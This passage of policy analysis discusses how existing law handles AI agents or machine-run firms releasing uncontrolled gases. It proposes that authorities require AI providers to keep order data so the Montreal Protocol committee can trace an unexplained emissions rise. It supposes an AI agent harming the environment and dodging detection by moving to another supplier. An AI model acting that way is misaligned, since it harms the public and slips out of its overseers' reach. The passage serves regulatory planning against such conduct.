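The case against a new regime is weaker when the release is legal. Existing law gives officials little to enforce if a gas is not on any control list, or if machine-run firms pollute within their permits. New environmental rules could fix this without mentioning AI. Existing law also does little about an agent that moves to another supplier, since someone would first have to find it through short-lived records.

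A much smaller change would be for national authorities to act on the records once scientists confirm an unexplained rise and trace it to a region. They could require AI providers to preserve any data on orders for the gas, and ask sellers in the region whether their customers used AI agents. The Montreal Protocol's committee can already request further information through the Secretariat, so it could put the question to the country concerned without an amendment. Authorities would have to require providers to preserve the data before the committee asks, because providers usually delete prompts after about a month and a country may take three months to reply.
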